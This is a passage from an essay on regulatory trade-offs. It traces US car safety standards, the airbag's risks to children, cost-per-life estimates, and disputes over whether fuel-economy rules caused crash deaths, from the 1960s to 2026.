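The evidence for candour is better in medicine. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of Covid-19 vaccines. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. The experiments measured reactions straight after reading, though, and the strongest argument for candour is about what happens months later, when people learn of a drawback that officials left out.

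How a speaker admits a cost also matters. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled decades of persuasion experiments and found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that raised it without answering it were the least persuasive. An advocate should therefore state the cost and explain why the measure is worth it, though this option is open only when the measure is in fact worth its cost.

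### From volunteers to legislators

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers judging invented cases, with nothing at stake. Senior politicians and officials seldom agree to take part in experiments, and samples are very small when they do. They may do better than these participants, because an agency has months to decide and a staff of economists. Finucane and colleagues found that the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was much weaker in people who weren't rushed.

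The taboo on weighing lives against money is harder for officials to escape, because even those who are comfortable with the comparison must answer to voters who aren't. Tetlock's traitor effect, in which people lose the trust of their own side, gives legislators a motive to avoid the subject.

Officials sometimes break taboos that conflict with another duty. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) applied this psychology to General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons in the Second World War. He argues that the taboo on such weapons can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another strong norm. For a general, protecting the lives of his own soldiers is an obvious one. This is only one historical case, but it involved a real decision.

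Institutions can also avoid the comparison. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies share out scarce goods that people need to stay alive. A society has to decide how much of a good to provide, and then who gets it. The first decision limits what the society will pay to save a life, so governments tend to obscure it. They may leave the second to a jury, a lottery or a market, so that no official appears to have chosen who dies.

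Kidney dialysis was one of their main examples. In the 1960s, when there were too few machines, some American hospitals had committees that picked which patients would live, and the public was appalled when it learned how they chose. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Nobody had to choose between kidney patients anymore, but the money was no longer available for people with other diseases, whose cases no committee had ever had to consider.

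Calabresi and Bobbitt saw some justification for such evasions, because a society that openly priced its members' lives would damage something it wants to protect. But every method of evasion violates some other value, so they thought societies move from one method to the next as people come to see what each is hiding.

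## Car safety standards set without weighing cost, and the airbag

Calabresi and Bobbitt described societies that use juries or lotteries to hide the price of a life. The US Congress took a simpler approach to cars in 1966, when it told officials to put safety first but never said how much money a given amount of protection was worth. Cost still affected nearly every later step, often in ways nobody had planned for.

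American carmakers had a slogan, "safety doesn't sell," that was the opposite of the no-conflict claim. They usually traced it to 1956, when Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts and Chevrolet outsold it. This was weak evidence, because Chevrolet also had a popular new V8 engine and many Ford buyers did pay extra for the padding. But the slogan described a real problem for a carmaker acting alone. If it spends money on a safer steering column, it has to charge more than its rivals for something buyers can't judge in a showroom. A rule that binds every carmaker removes that disadvantage.

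The industry did not welcome the rules. In 1971 Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, told President Nixon that "safety has really killed all of our business", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, part of a collection of industry warnings about regulation. His claim is hard to reconcile with Simons's (2024) estimate, in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, that the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) had added an average of $177 to a 1971 car, in 2019 dollars, or around 1% of its price.

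### "The overriding consideration"

A Senate subcommittee held 11 hearings on car safety in 1965 and 1966, and the bill that followed passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 365 to 0, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Officials had not yet written the standards, so members of Congress did not have to vote on what safety would cost.

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* requires each standard to be "practicable", to serve a real safety need and to set out its demands objectively. Officials must also consider whether a standard is "reasonable, practicable and appropriate" for the type of vehicle. These requirements don't mention cost, but the congressional committees ranked it below safety in their reports. The Senate committee wrote that safety "shall be the overriding consideration in the issuance of standards", although officials would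 "necessarily consider reasonableness of cost". The House committee called safety "the paramount purpose of this bill" and interpreted "practicable" to include economic factors.

Officials therefore had to ask whether the industry could afford a standard, but not whether the protection was worth the money. Suppose a $50 part goes into 10 million cars a year and saves one life a year. The industry could easily afford it, even though it would cost $500 million per life saved.

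### Forcing the technology

Technology-forcing means setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry must develop technology that can. The test case was Standard 208, which covers how cars protect their occupants in a crash. At first it required only seat belts. Few people wore them, so in 1969 officials proposed passive restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything. The main candidates were the airbag and a belt that wraps itself around the passenger when the door closes.

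Four carmakers and a group of importers sued, arguing in the Sixth Circuit case *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The judges disagreed because a House committee had already rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to manufacturers' pace of innovation, and because a law limited to existing devices would have left the country in the same position as before 1966.

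The judges held that NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but that it could set targets firms would miss "unless they diverted more of their resources" to safety technology. The judges were franker on this subject than politicians usually are, since they conceded that work on airbags takes engineers away from other work.

The carmakers won on a narrower point about the official crash-test dummy. It could have a stiff neck or a floppy one and still meet its specification, so two properly run tests of the same car could give different results. The judges held that the government could require firms to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. They told NHTSA to specify the dummy properly and delay the passive restraint deadline until a reasonable time afterwards. Judge William Miller, dissenting in part,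 objected that this would indefinitely postpone a device likely to prevent many deaths.

The court also sent back the question of convertibles, because a soft-top car can't pass a rollover test in which the dummy's arms must stay inside. On this point, at least, lawmakers had anticipated the problem. The Senate committee had written that it did not want standards to eliminate popular types of car.

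### The car that wouldn't start

While the airbag was in development, NHTSA let carmakers install an ignition interlock as a stopgap in cars built from August 1973. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their belts. Most carmakers chose it. They had told the court in 1972 that NHTSA should try to get people to wear belts, by interlocks or by law, before giving up on belts.

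The cost to drivers was small by the usual way of counting. If 10 million cars each make three trips a day and fastening a belt takes five seconds, drivers lose about 15 million hours a year. At the average wage of the time, roughly $4 an hour, that comes to about $6 a year per car. The interlock also increased belt use. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that about 59% of the drivers he observed in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models.

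People hated the seat-belt interlock. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Drivers minded losing control of their own cars, and no official estimate included that loss.

Congress banned the interlock in October 1974, about a year after it reached showrooms. The same law banned the continuous buzzer, a much milder reminder, and gave Congress a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts. President Ford still urged all Americans to "buckle up for safety" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974). Officials had treated drivers' annoyance as negligible, and as a result they lost the interlock and put the airbag at risk.

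### Twenty-two years of passive restraints

In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court counted about 60 official notices on Standard 208 and described a requirement that had been "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again".

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Officials propose airbags in new cars by January 1972 |
| 1972 | After several delays, the deadline for full passive protection is August 1975, until the Sixth Circuit puts it off |
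| 1974 | Congress bans the interlock and reserves a veto |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it for 1982 to 1984 models |
| 1981 | Under Secretary Andrew Lewis, NHTSA first delays the requirement and then rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court orders NHTSA to think again |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole requires airbags or automatic belts, with an escape clause |
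| 1991 | Congress requires airbags, starting with all 1998 model cars |

Politics caused some of the delay. A history of the airbag from the IIHS, Robertson's institute, has a section on the early 1970s headed "A Presidential Intervention and Another Delay". The interlock also caused some of it. Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win people over, which Adams cancelled as unnecessary. The trial might also have shown that airbags could kill small children, though half a million cars would probably have produced only a handful of such deaths.

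In 1981 the car industry was in deep trouble, and a new executive order from President Reagan told agencies to adopt rules only if their benefits outweighed their costs, as far as the law allowed. NHTSA said the standard might do almost no good. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Instead they planned automatic belts for about 99%, mostly a kind that an owner could detach once and never use again. The standard let firms choose their own method, as economists like rules to do, and they chose a cheap one that might not work. NHTSA thought it unreasonable to spend $1 billion on this and warned of "poisoning" public feeling about safety, a fear that went back to the interlock.

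The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it never discussed requiring airbags, the obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem. The justices agreed that NHTSA was right to consider costs, but told it to bear in mind that Congress had put safety first. The court split five to four on the belts themselves. The dissenters thought NHTSA had adequately explained why it expected little benefit from detachable belts.

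According to the LSU Law Center, Dole required airbags or automatic belts in all cars after 1989 unless state laws requiring people to wear seat belts covered two-thirds of the population. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws, and they did. Many states passed them, but too few of those laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the requirement.

By then safety had started to attract car buyers. In 1990 Chrysler, now run by Iacocca, put driver airbags in all its American-made cars and advertised them. When Congress made airbags compulsory the next year, it was partly requiring what the market had already begun to provide.

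### Twelve thousand lives a year

NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it put the figure at 9,000. Once airbags were common, the measured number of lives saved was much smaller. NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving 2,796 lives in 2006, and NHTSA (2015) gives 2,388 for 2013.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasts also covered automatic belts and assumed that every car had either those or airbags. But the forecasts were wrong about the airbag too. As late as 1984, NHTSA thought that an airbag alone would cut a front occupant's risk of dying by 20 to 40%, but the measured figure was about 14%. Sceptics had said at the time that the agency's estimates were too high. A letter on NHTSA's website, objecting to its refusal to exempt some of Chrysler's 1982 cars, complained of the agency's "historical" overestimation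 of the benefits of passive restraints.

The largest error was about seat belt use. In the 1972 case both sides accepted that few people wore belts, and the court cited a projection that no device or law would get more than 60% of people to wear them. By 2013, 87% did. An airbag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt.

Seat belts saved 12,584 lives in 2013, five times as many as airbags. Together they saved nearly 15,000, on the scale that officials had promised, but most of those savings came from a device that people fasten themselves. The carmakers who argued in 1972 for raising belt use made the better forecast, but they did little to bring in belt laws until Dole's escape clause gave them a reason.

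### The children in the front seat

A passive restraint has to protect someone who isn't wearing a belt. In practice the airbag had to stop an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash into a barrier, so it had to be large and inflate very fast. Anyone close to it when it opened was hit with its full force. The people most at risk were babies in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by braking, and short drivers who sat close to the wheel.

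By 15 November 1996, according to NHTSA, airbags had killed 32 passengers, 31 of them children, and 19 drivers. They had saved an estimated 164 passengers and 1,500 drivers, so passenger airbags had killed about one person for every five they saved. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues at the IIHS found that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front passengers overall, but that children under ten were 34% more likely to die in a frontal crash if the car had one.

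Engineers had known about the danger airbags posed to children for more than twenty years. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit noted that one airbag maker, Eaton, expected to soon solve the problem of harm to children who are close to the dashboard when an airbag goes off. The judges treated this as one of several development problems, along with noise and unreliable sensors. In 1979 General Motors reported tests suggesting that an airbag could seriously injure or kill a small child who was too close to it.

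Little of this reached parents. In July 1980 NHTSA said that experience on the road had confirmed its estimates of "life-saving and injury-preventing benefits". Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA from 1977 to 1981, said in the early 1980s that airbags suited people of all sizes, from little children to very large men. NHTSA warned in 1991 against putting rear-facing baby seats in front of an airbag, but it did not order prominent warning labels until late 1996.

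Defenders of the airbag had a reason to play down its risk to children, since the industry and its allies would have used any admission against a rule that was already in danger of being dropped. Their silence still did harm, because parents could easily have avoided the risk. A child in the back seat is safe from the front airbag, and safer in most other crashes too. Parents who have heard only that airbags protect everyone don't know that the airbag is a reason to move a child to the back.

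Carmakers redesigned airbags quickly once the deaths were public. In 1997 NHTSA eased the test for unbelted occupants, and most 1998 models had less powerful airbags. Some owners could get a switch to turn the airbag off. In 2000, on orders from Congress, NHTSA required airbags that adjust to the person in the seat, tested with dummies of infants, young children and small women. Carmakers phased these in by the 2007 model year. NHTSA credits the result to a joint effort by government, carmakers, insurers, police and the media. By 2008 airbags had killed more than 290 people, most of them children, and nearly 90% of the deaths were in cars made before 1998.

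When NHTSA compared the weaker airbags of 1998 and 1999 with the older ones, it found far fewer deaths among children and no significant change for drivers. Much of the older airbags' extra force had added no protection, so reducing it improved safety with almost no trade-off. The change came only after airbags had killed children, because the official test used a dummy the size of an average man, and a carmaker could pass it without learning what its airbag would do to a child.

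### The whole bill

Simons, who formerly directed NHTSA's regulatory analysis, used reports from contractors who took cars apart and priced the pieces. He estimates that safety equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average car in 2019, about 9% of its price and 7% of its weight. The standards themselves accounted for $1,604 of that. The other $824 was for equipment that carmakers were already fitting before NHTSA proposed a rule, which is further evidence against the slogan that safety doesn't sell.

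Buyers pay this cost through the price of the car. The burden is greatest for people who buy cheap cars, because an airbag costs about as much in a small hatchback as in a luxury saloon.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) compares a total cost of $1.05 trillion, including fuel to carry the extra weight, with benefits of $17.3 trillion. Most of those benefits are the dollar value assigned to the years and quality of life saved. Counting only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, the benefits are $3.7 trillion, still more than three times the cost.

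These totals overstate the standards' net benefit in some ways. In its announcement, NHTSA credits the standards with all the benefits, but Simons and colleagues attribute 37% of them to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. The benefits also depend on people wearing seat belts, which owes much to state laws and police enforcement. The costs leave out publicity campaigns, as Simons and colleagues acknowledge, and also drivers' time and irritation. Still, the missing costs would have to be more than fifteen times the counted ones to cancel the gain.

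Safety standards can be cost-effective as a group even if one of them is not. In an older paper, *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards*, Kahane divided a year's spending on safety equipment by the lives the equipment saved that year, and got about $544,000 per life for 2002. The same rough method works for single devices, using Simons's prices and the number of vehicles Americans buy in a year.

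| Device | Cost per car (2019 dollars) | Lives saved a year | Rough cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | $206 | 12,584 (in 2013) | $0.3 million |
| Frontal airbags | $365 | 2,388 (in 2013) | $2.4 million |
| Tyre pressure monitors | $156 | about 120 (NHTSA's forecast) | $22 million |

The Department of Transportation valued a life at about $9 million in 2013, so the airbag was well worth its cost even though it fell far short of its forecast. The tyre-pressure monitor looks poor by this measure, although it prevents thousands of injuries and saves some fuel. Congress ordered the monitor in 2000 after a scandal over Firestone tyres, without first asking what it would cost per life saved.

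### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the standards had saved no lives on balance. He reasoned that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and so will drive faster or pay less attention. If safety devices cut a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20% but drivers have 25% more crashes, the number of occupant deaths stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians get no protection from a padded dashboard, so their deaths would rise with the number of crashes.

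Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman projected the pre-1966 trend forward and found that actual deaths roughly matched it. He also found signs that fewer occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as his theory predicted.

Peltzman agreed that people were more likely to survive a given crash, but asked whether there were more crashes. In 1976 GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, reported 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model years, which doesn't answer his question. The method that produces NHTSA's totals has the same weakness. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* uses a statistical model to estimate, from actual fatal crashes and each device's measured effectiveness, how many more people would have died in those crashes without the device. The model can't estimate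 how many of the crashes happened because drivers felt safe.

The US traffic death rate fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019. That fall doesn't by itself show how much the safety standards reduced deaths, because the rate had been falling for decades before the first standard.

Better tests have mostly contradicted Peltzman. Robertson pointed out that Peltzman's figures for deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing fast for other reasons. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found some riskier driving, but also a clear net saving of lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that adopted belt laws at different times. In 2003 they reported that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, and they found no significant sign of more careless driving.

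The best evidence for Peltzman's argument concerns equipment that drivers can feel working. In Munich, researchers followed a taxi fleet in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver brake hard without skidding. Those cabs had about as many accidents as the others, and observers who rode in them without identifying themselves saw more aggressive driving. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) studied drivers in Washington State and concluded that people with airbags and anti-lock brakes cancelled out the added safety by driving faster. People who chose those cars may already have differed from other drivers, and the researchers tried to correct for this statistically.

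Complete offsetting is therefore unlikely, but partial offsetting is plausible for some devices. If riskier driving had cancelled half of the benefits that Simons and colleagues count, the remaining benefits would still be about eight times the cost. But some of the harm from that driving would have fallen on pedestrians and cyclists, whom the equipment did not protect.

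## Fuel economy and crash deaths: an agency told to admit its choice

Peltzman thought safety rules could cause deaths by changing how people drive. Rules with other aims can also cause deaths if they lead people to drive more dangerous cars. In 1975, after an oil crisis, Congress required each carmaker's new cars to meet a minimum average fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). NHTSA, which writes the crash safety rules, also runs these corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards. A carmaker can raise its average by building smaller, lighter cars, and other things being equal, people are more likely to die in a small car than in a large one.

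The standard reached 27.5 mpg for 1985 models, and NHTSA could adjust it after that. In 1988, at the request of several carmakers, NHTSA lowered the 1989 standard to 26.5 mpg. In May 1989 it decided to keep the 1990 standard at 27.5. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, had argued that doing so would kill people. NHTSA replied that it had no evidence of any harm to safety.

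Kazman, the lawyer who argued the case, wrote in *CEI's CAFE Litigation*, a collection of the rulings, that CEI raised the subject of crash deaths because it expected the attention to lead to weaker standards. If it didn't, he thought the public would at least learn the programme's human toll.

### "Choice means giving something up"

Judge Stephen Williams opened the majority opinion with that sentence in *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, ruled 2–1 for CEI. The majority broke CEI's argument into four propositions and said NHTSA could win by adequately explaining why any one of them was false.

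| Proposition | NHTSA's answer | The majority's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The 27.5 standard constrains carmakers | It would not change their 1990 plans | NHTSA conceded that it would affect later years |
| Carmakers will respond by making their cars smaller on average | They "should be able to" use better technology instead | NHTSA never found that they would |
| Drivers will find it harder to get large cars | They can buy from another firm, buy a minivan or keep their old car | None of these offers the same safety at the same price |
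| A large car is safer than a small one, other things being equal | Agreed | |

NHTSA's best evidence was that between 1982 and 1987 the average new car gained 1.6 mpg and two pounds in weight, so carmakers had saved fuel without shrinking their cars. The majority rejected this comparison. Petrol had become cheaper and buyers wanted bigger cars, so the average car would have gained much more weight without the standard. As in the workshop with the tool board, fuel economy and weight had risen together even though the push for one held back the other.

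According to the majority, NHTSA had three options. It could have said that the fuel law didn't require it to consider safety, an argument the judges thought had a fair chance of winning. It could have studied the evidence and, if the danger was real, said that saving fuel was worth the lives lost. Or it could have "fudged the analysis" and asserted that the standard did not reduce safety at all, which the judges said it had done.

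As a sample of the second course, the judges imagined NHTSA writing that the standard might cost "say, 200-to-500 American lives a year for ten years" but would reduce oil imports by 50,000 to 400,000 barrels a year. This was an illustration and not a finding. They said the true number was uncertain and did not matter to the ruling, because even several dozen deaths a year would oblige NHTSA to decide whether the fuel was worth them. The oil figure shows how loosely they were speaking. At the $20 or so that a barrel then cost, 400,000 barrels is $8 million, and no agency would defend 200 deaths a year on those terms. (They may have meant barrels a day.)

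Chief Judge Abner Mikva made a good case in dissent. The dispute was over one mile per gallon in one model year, and Ford had testified that it would not change its plans whatever NHTSA decided. Ford planned to use credits, which carmakers earn by beating the standard in one year and can use in another. GM's 1990 cars were almost 100 pounds heavier than its 1986 cars but got better mileage. Mikva thought that NHTSA had considered the trade-off and reasonably concluded that keeping the standard would not make cars less safe. He conceded that it might be "hyperbole" to say that one mile per gallon would have no effect, but he did not think judges should second-guess an expert agency that was keeping a standard Congress had chosen.

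He was probably right that the effect was small, but the majority was also right that a belief about what carmakers should be able to do is not an estimate of what they will do.

### A better-documented denial

In October 1992 NHTSA asked carmakers what they would do differently if it lowered the 1990 standard after all. The 1990 cars had been on the road for years, so a lower standard could only give the firms more credits to use on other models. No firm named any change it would make to its cars' size, mix or prices. Ford said the standard had not made its cars smaller, and GM said only that extra credits could in some cases help manufacturers offer larger cars later.

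NHTSA also argued that fuel-saving technology wasn't pricing people out of large cars. Most of it had paid for itself in fuel savings within four years, and it worked on cars of every size. The agency kept the standard and again found no significant harm to safety.

CEI sued again, and different judges upheld NHTSA in a second ruling under the same name by the D.C. Circuit (1995). Judge Douglas Ginsburg found CEI's position "intuitively appealing", but no carmaker was on record saying that it would have built heavier cars under a lower standard. He criticized NHTSA for the way it had dismissed a study that blamed fuel rules for lighter, deadlier cars. The agency had suggested that buyers might have come to prefer small cars, but offered no evidence. Ginsburg compared this to arguing that airline regulation had no effect because all travellers preferred gourmet meals to cheap fares. He called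 the failure "troubling" but not enough to overturn the decision.

The first panel had told NHTSA to face its choice between fuel economy and safety. The agency again denied that it faced one, this time with better documentation, and the second panel accepted this. The 1995 ruling covers one standard for one year, on the evidence in the record, and does not settle whether the programme as a whole increased crash deaths.

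### How many deaths?

The study NHTSA had dismissed was by Robert Crandall and John Graham, the economists who had earlier found that safety standards saved lives. In *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Automobile Safety* (1989), they estimated that CAFE had made the average 1989 car 500 pounds lighter and raised its occupants' risk of death by 14 to 27%, which would mean 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths in 1989 cars over ten years.

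Ledbetter (1989), in *Automobile Safety and Fuel Economy*, called the study's assumptions seriously flawed and its information outdated. He worked for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which favours strict fuel rules as firmly as CEI opposes them. Ahmad and Greene (2005), in *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety*, looked for a link between fuel economy and traffic deaths in national figures over time and found no support for Crandall and Graham's result.

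USA Today (1999) reported that an NHTSA study from 1989 to 1991, done while the agency's lawyers were defending the 1990 standard, linked the shrinking of cars between 1975 and 1985 to nearly 2,000 additional deaths. The newspaper also produced the most quoted figure in the debate, 46,000 deaths through 1998. It multiplied an IIHS estimate of 10,656 extra deaths in one- and two-year-old cars by about four to cover older cars. This assumes that the effect is as large in an eight-year-old car as in a new one, though the head of the IIHS thought the calculation reasonable.

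The most authoritative estimate came in 2002 from a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. It concluded that the lighter and smaller cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993, a year in which about 40,000 people died on American roads. The committee attributed only "some" of the shrinkage to CAFE, since fuel prices and carmakers' wish to save on materials had also encouraged it. It did not attribute all the extra deaths to the fuel rules, though people often quote the whole range that way.

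Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented on safety and thought the true effect might have been zero. They argued mainly from physics. When two cars collide head-on, the lighter one's speed changes more, in proportion to the ratio of the weights, and the risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of that change. If one car weighs twice as much as the other, people in the lighter car are about 16 times as likely to die. But only the ratio matters, so if every car lost a tenth of its weight, nobody in such a collision would be worse off.

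The table applies this to two cars that meet at a combined speed of 60 mph, with one person in each.

| Weights (pounds) | Lighter car's change in speed | Heavier car's change in speed | Combined risk of death (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 40 mph | 20 mph | 100 |
| 1,800 and 3,600 | 40 mph | 20 mph | 100 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 36 mph | 24 mph | 74 |
| 1,500 and 4,000 | 44 mph | 16 mph | 136 |

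Making the lightest vehicles lighter increases crash deaths, but making the heaviest ones lighter reduces deaths overall, even though their own occupants lose some protection.

Cars also crash without hitting other cars. The 1992 majority had expected the physics argument and answered that small cars would probably always be deadlier "[u]nless NHTSA outlaws trucks and trees". The dissenters' own calculation partly supports this. Using Kahane's 1997 figures for NHTSA, they estimated that making every car and light truck 10% lighter would add 16 deaths a year in collisions with other road users and 830 in rollovers and crashes into fixed objects. Greene and Keller doubted the figure of 830, because light cars did as well as heavy ones when NHTSA crashed them into a barrier. They also thought it nearly impossible to separate the effect of small cars from that of the young drivers who tend to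 own them. Evans, in *Does CAFE Kill?*, a defence of the majority, called Greene "an environmental zealot".

The estimates are uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't support what NHTSA said in 1989. Nearly every estimate that isolates an effect of smaller cars finds that some people died as a result. The better objections are about how many died and how far the rules were to blame.

### Setting the target by the size of the car

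The National Research Council committee also suggested avoiding the trade-off between fuel economy and safety by basing each vehicle's target on its weight or size. Under a single standard for all cars, a firm gets closer to its target by selling more small ones, and the change would remove that advantage.

Suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of large cars that get 22 mpg and small cars that get 35. Its average is 27.0 mpg (the law averages fuel used per mile, so this is below the midpoint), which fails a standard of 27.5. If it discounts the small cars until they make up 60% of sales, its average rises to 28.3 and it complies without making any car more efficient. Now suppose each size has its own target, 23 mpg for the large car and 36 for the small one. With equal sales, the firm's combined target is 28.1, and it falls about 1 mpg short. If small cars rise to 60% of sales, its average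 is again 28.3, but its target rises to 29.4, so it is still about 1 mpg short and can comply only by making its cars more efficient.

NHTSA adopted size-based targets for light trucks in 2006, and in 2007 Congress required something similar for cars. The agency chose footprint, the area between a vehicle's four wheels. A carmaker can lower a weight-based target by adding ballast, but it can't easily change a footprint, and it can still make a vehicle lighter by replacing steel with aluminium without changing its target. Media Matters' *Don't believe the right-wing lie* is partisan, but it quotes a spokesman for the IIHS, whose figures had gone into the 46,000 estimate. He said that the footprint system "addressed safety concerns that IIHS raised in the past".

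The redesign also had drawbacks. Selling smaller cars is a cheap way to save fuel, but the new rule no longer rewards it. In 2012 the engineers Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos estimated that footprint targets encouraged carmakers to make vehicles bigger, which would cancel part of the fuel savings. Light trucks also kept easier targets than cars, which encourages firms to sell the heavy vehicles that are most dangerous to other road users. The economist Mark Jacobsen found that the older system of separate standards for cars and trucks made roads less safe, and that a single standard would be safer.

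### The safety case for weaker fuel rules

NHTSA had once denied that fuel standards lead to deaths. But in August 2018 it and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level through 2026 instead of tightening them each year. The agencies said the freeze would prevent 12,700 crash deaths over the lifetimes of vehicles built up to 2029.

The agencies also claimed that their proposal involved no conflict between safety and the environment. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and EPA Propose Fuel Economy Standards for MY 2021-2026 Vehicles* (2018), the EPA's acting head, Andrew Wheeler, said, "More realistic standards can save lives while continuing to improve the environment." *The Facts on Fuel Economy Standards* (2019), an article by FactCheck.org, reports that the agencies' own analysis predicted the country would burn about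 half a million more barrels of oil a day than under the existing rules. Wheeler's statement could still be true compared with the past, since new cars would keep replacing dirtier old ones. But choosing between two rules requires comparing them with each other, as the 1992 majority had told NHTSA.

The agencies expected to save the 12,700 lives in three ways: cheaper new cars would persuade more people to replace old, less safe ones, carmakers would not have to cut weight, and people would drive less because their cars would cost more to run. About half or more of the lives came from less driving, and very few from weight, the subject of the old dispute. Driving less prevents crashes, but people also lose the trips they would have made. The headline number left out the value of those trips, though the agencies' full accounts included it, and it roughly cancelled the gain from fewer crashes.

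Bento, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Flawed Analyses of US Auto Fuel Economy Standards*, found a larger problem. The agencies' model predicted that cheaper cars would leave the country with 6 million fewer vehicles in 2029, although lower prices ought to increase the number. The smaller fleet reduced the predicted miles driven and accidents. With the missing vehicles included, the $90.7 billion that the agencies expected to save from fewer deaths and less damage fell to nearly nothing.

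Kenneth Gillingham also found that the agencies had treated a quarterly figure as an annual one, and told FactCheck.org that correcting this alone would cut the estimate of 12,700 deaths by a third. William Charmley, an EPA official, had warned before publication that the model was "clearly wrong". After his staff corrected some of its errors, they estimated that the freeze would lead to 17 more deaths a year, not counting the effect of people driving less.

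After the critics' corrections, Bento and colleagues still found that the freeze had a net benefit of $64 billion, down from $176 billion, using the agencies' estimates of what fuel-saving technology cost. They thought those estimates were much too high, and lowering them by about a quarter would have eliminated the benefit. An honest case for the freeze would therefore have been that it would make cars cheaper.

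The final rule in 2020 tightened the standards by 1.5% a year instead of about 5%, and NHTSA's *More Safe, Clean, Fuel-Efficient Vehicles Will Be on Our Roads* lowered the claim to about 3,300 fewer deaths. Part of the drop came from the milder rule, so the errors don't account for all of it.

After President Biden's officials tightened the standards again, President Trump's loosened them in September 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that opposes the change, says in *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026) that new vehicles will average 34.9 mpg by 2031, instead of 50.4 under the old rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize "Freedom Means Affordable Cars" Initiative* promises that the new rule will cut $1,300 from the average price of a new vehicle and save 1,900 lives "by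 encouraging new car sales". The top of the announcement lists benefits but no costs, though the environmental group estimates that the old rule would have saved 64 billion gallons of petrol.

The estimate of 1,900 lives depends on the price cut, which is doubtful. In 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing the standards to zero. If carmakers could already ignore the old rule without paying a fine, loosening it can't lower prices by much, unless they would have obeyed it anyway.

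The two organisations that argued over Crandall and Graham's study in the 1980s both commented on the looser rule in February 2026. Lewis (2026), writing for CEI, strongly supported it, and the energy-efficiency council opposed it.

### "Faster, smarter and safer"

Regulators now talk about self-driving cars as if safety and innovation do not conflict. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles, describing a race with China and promising national rules that would both spur innovation and put safety first. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, lists similar aims, starting with safety and then the removal of "unnecessary barriers". Duffy said the plan would let companies build "faster, smarter and safer than ever before".

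For some of these barriers, the claim is true. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) reported that these vehicles would no longer need a manual brake pedal. The pedal protects nobody in a car without a driver, so dropping the requirement saves money and gives up almost no safety.

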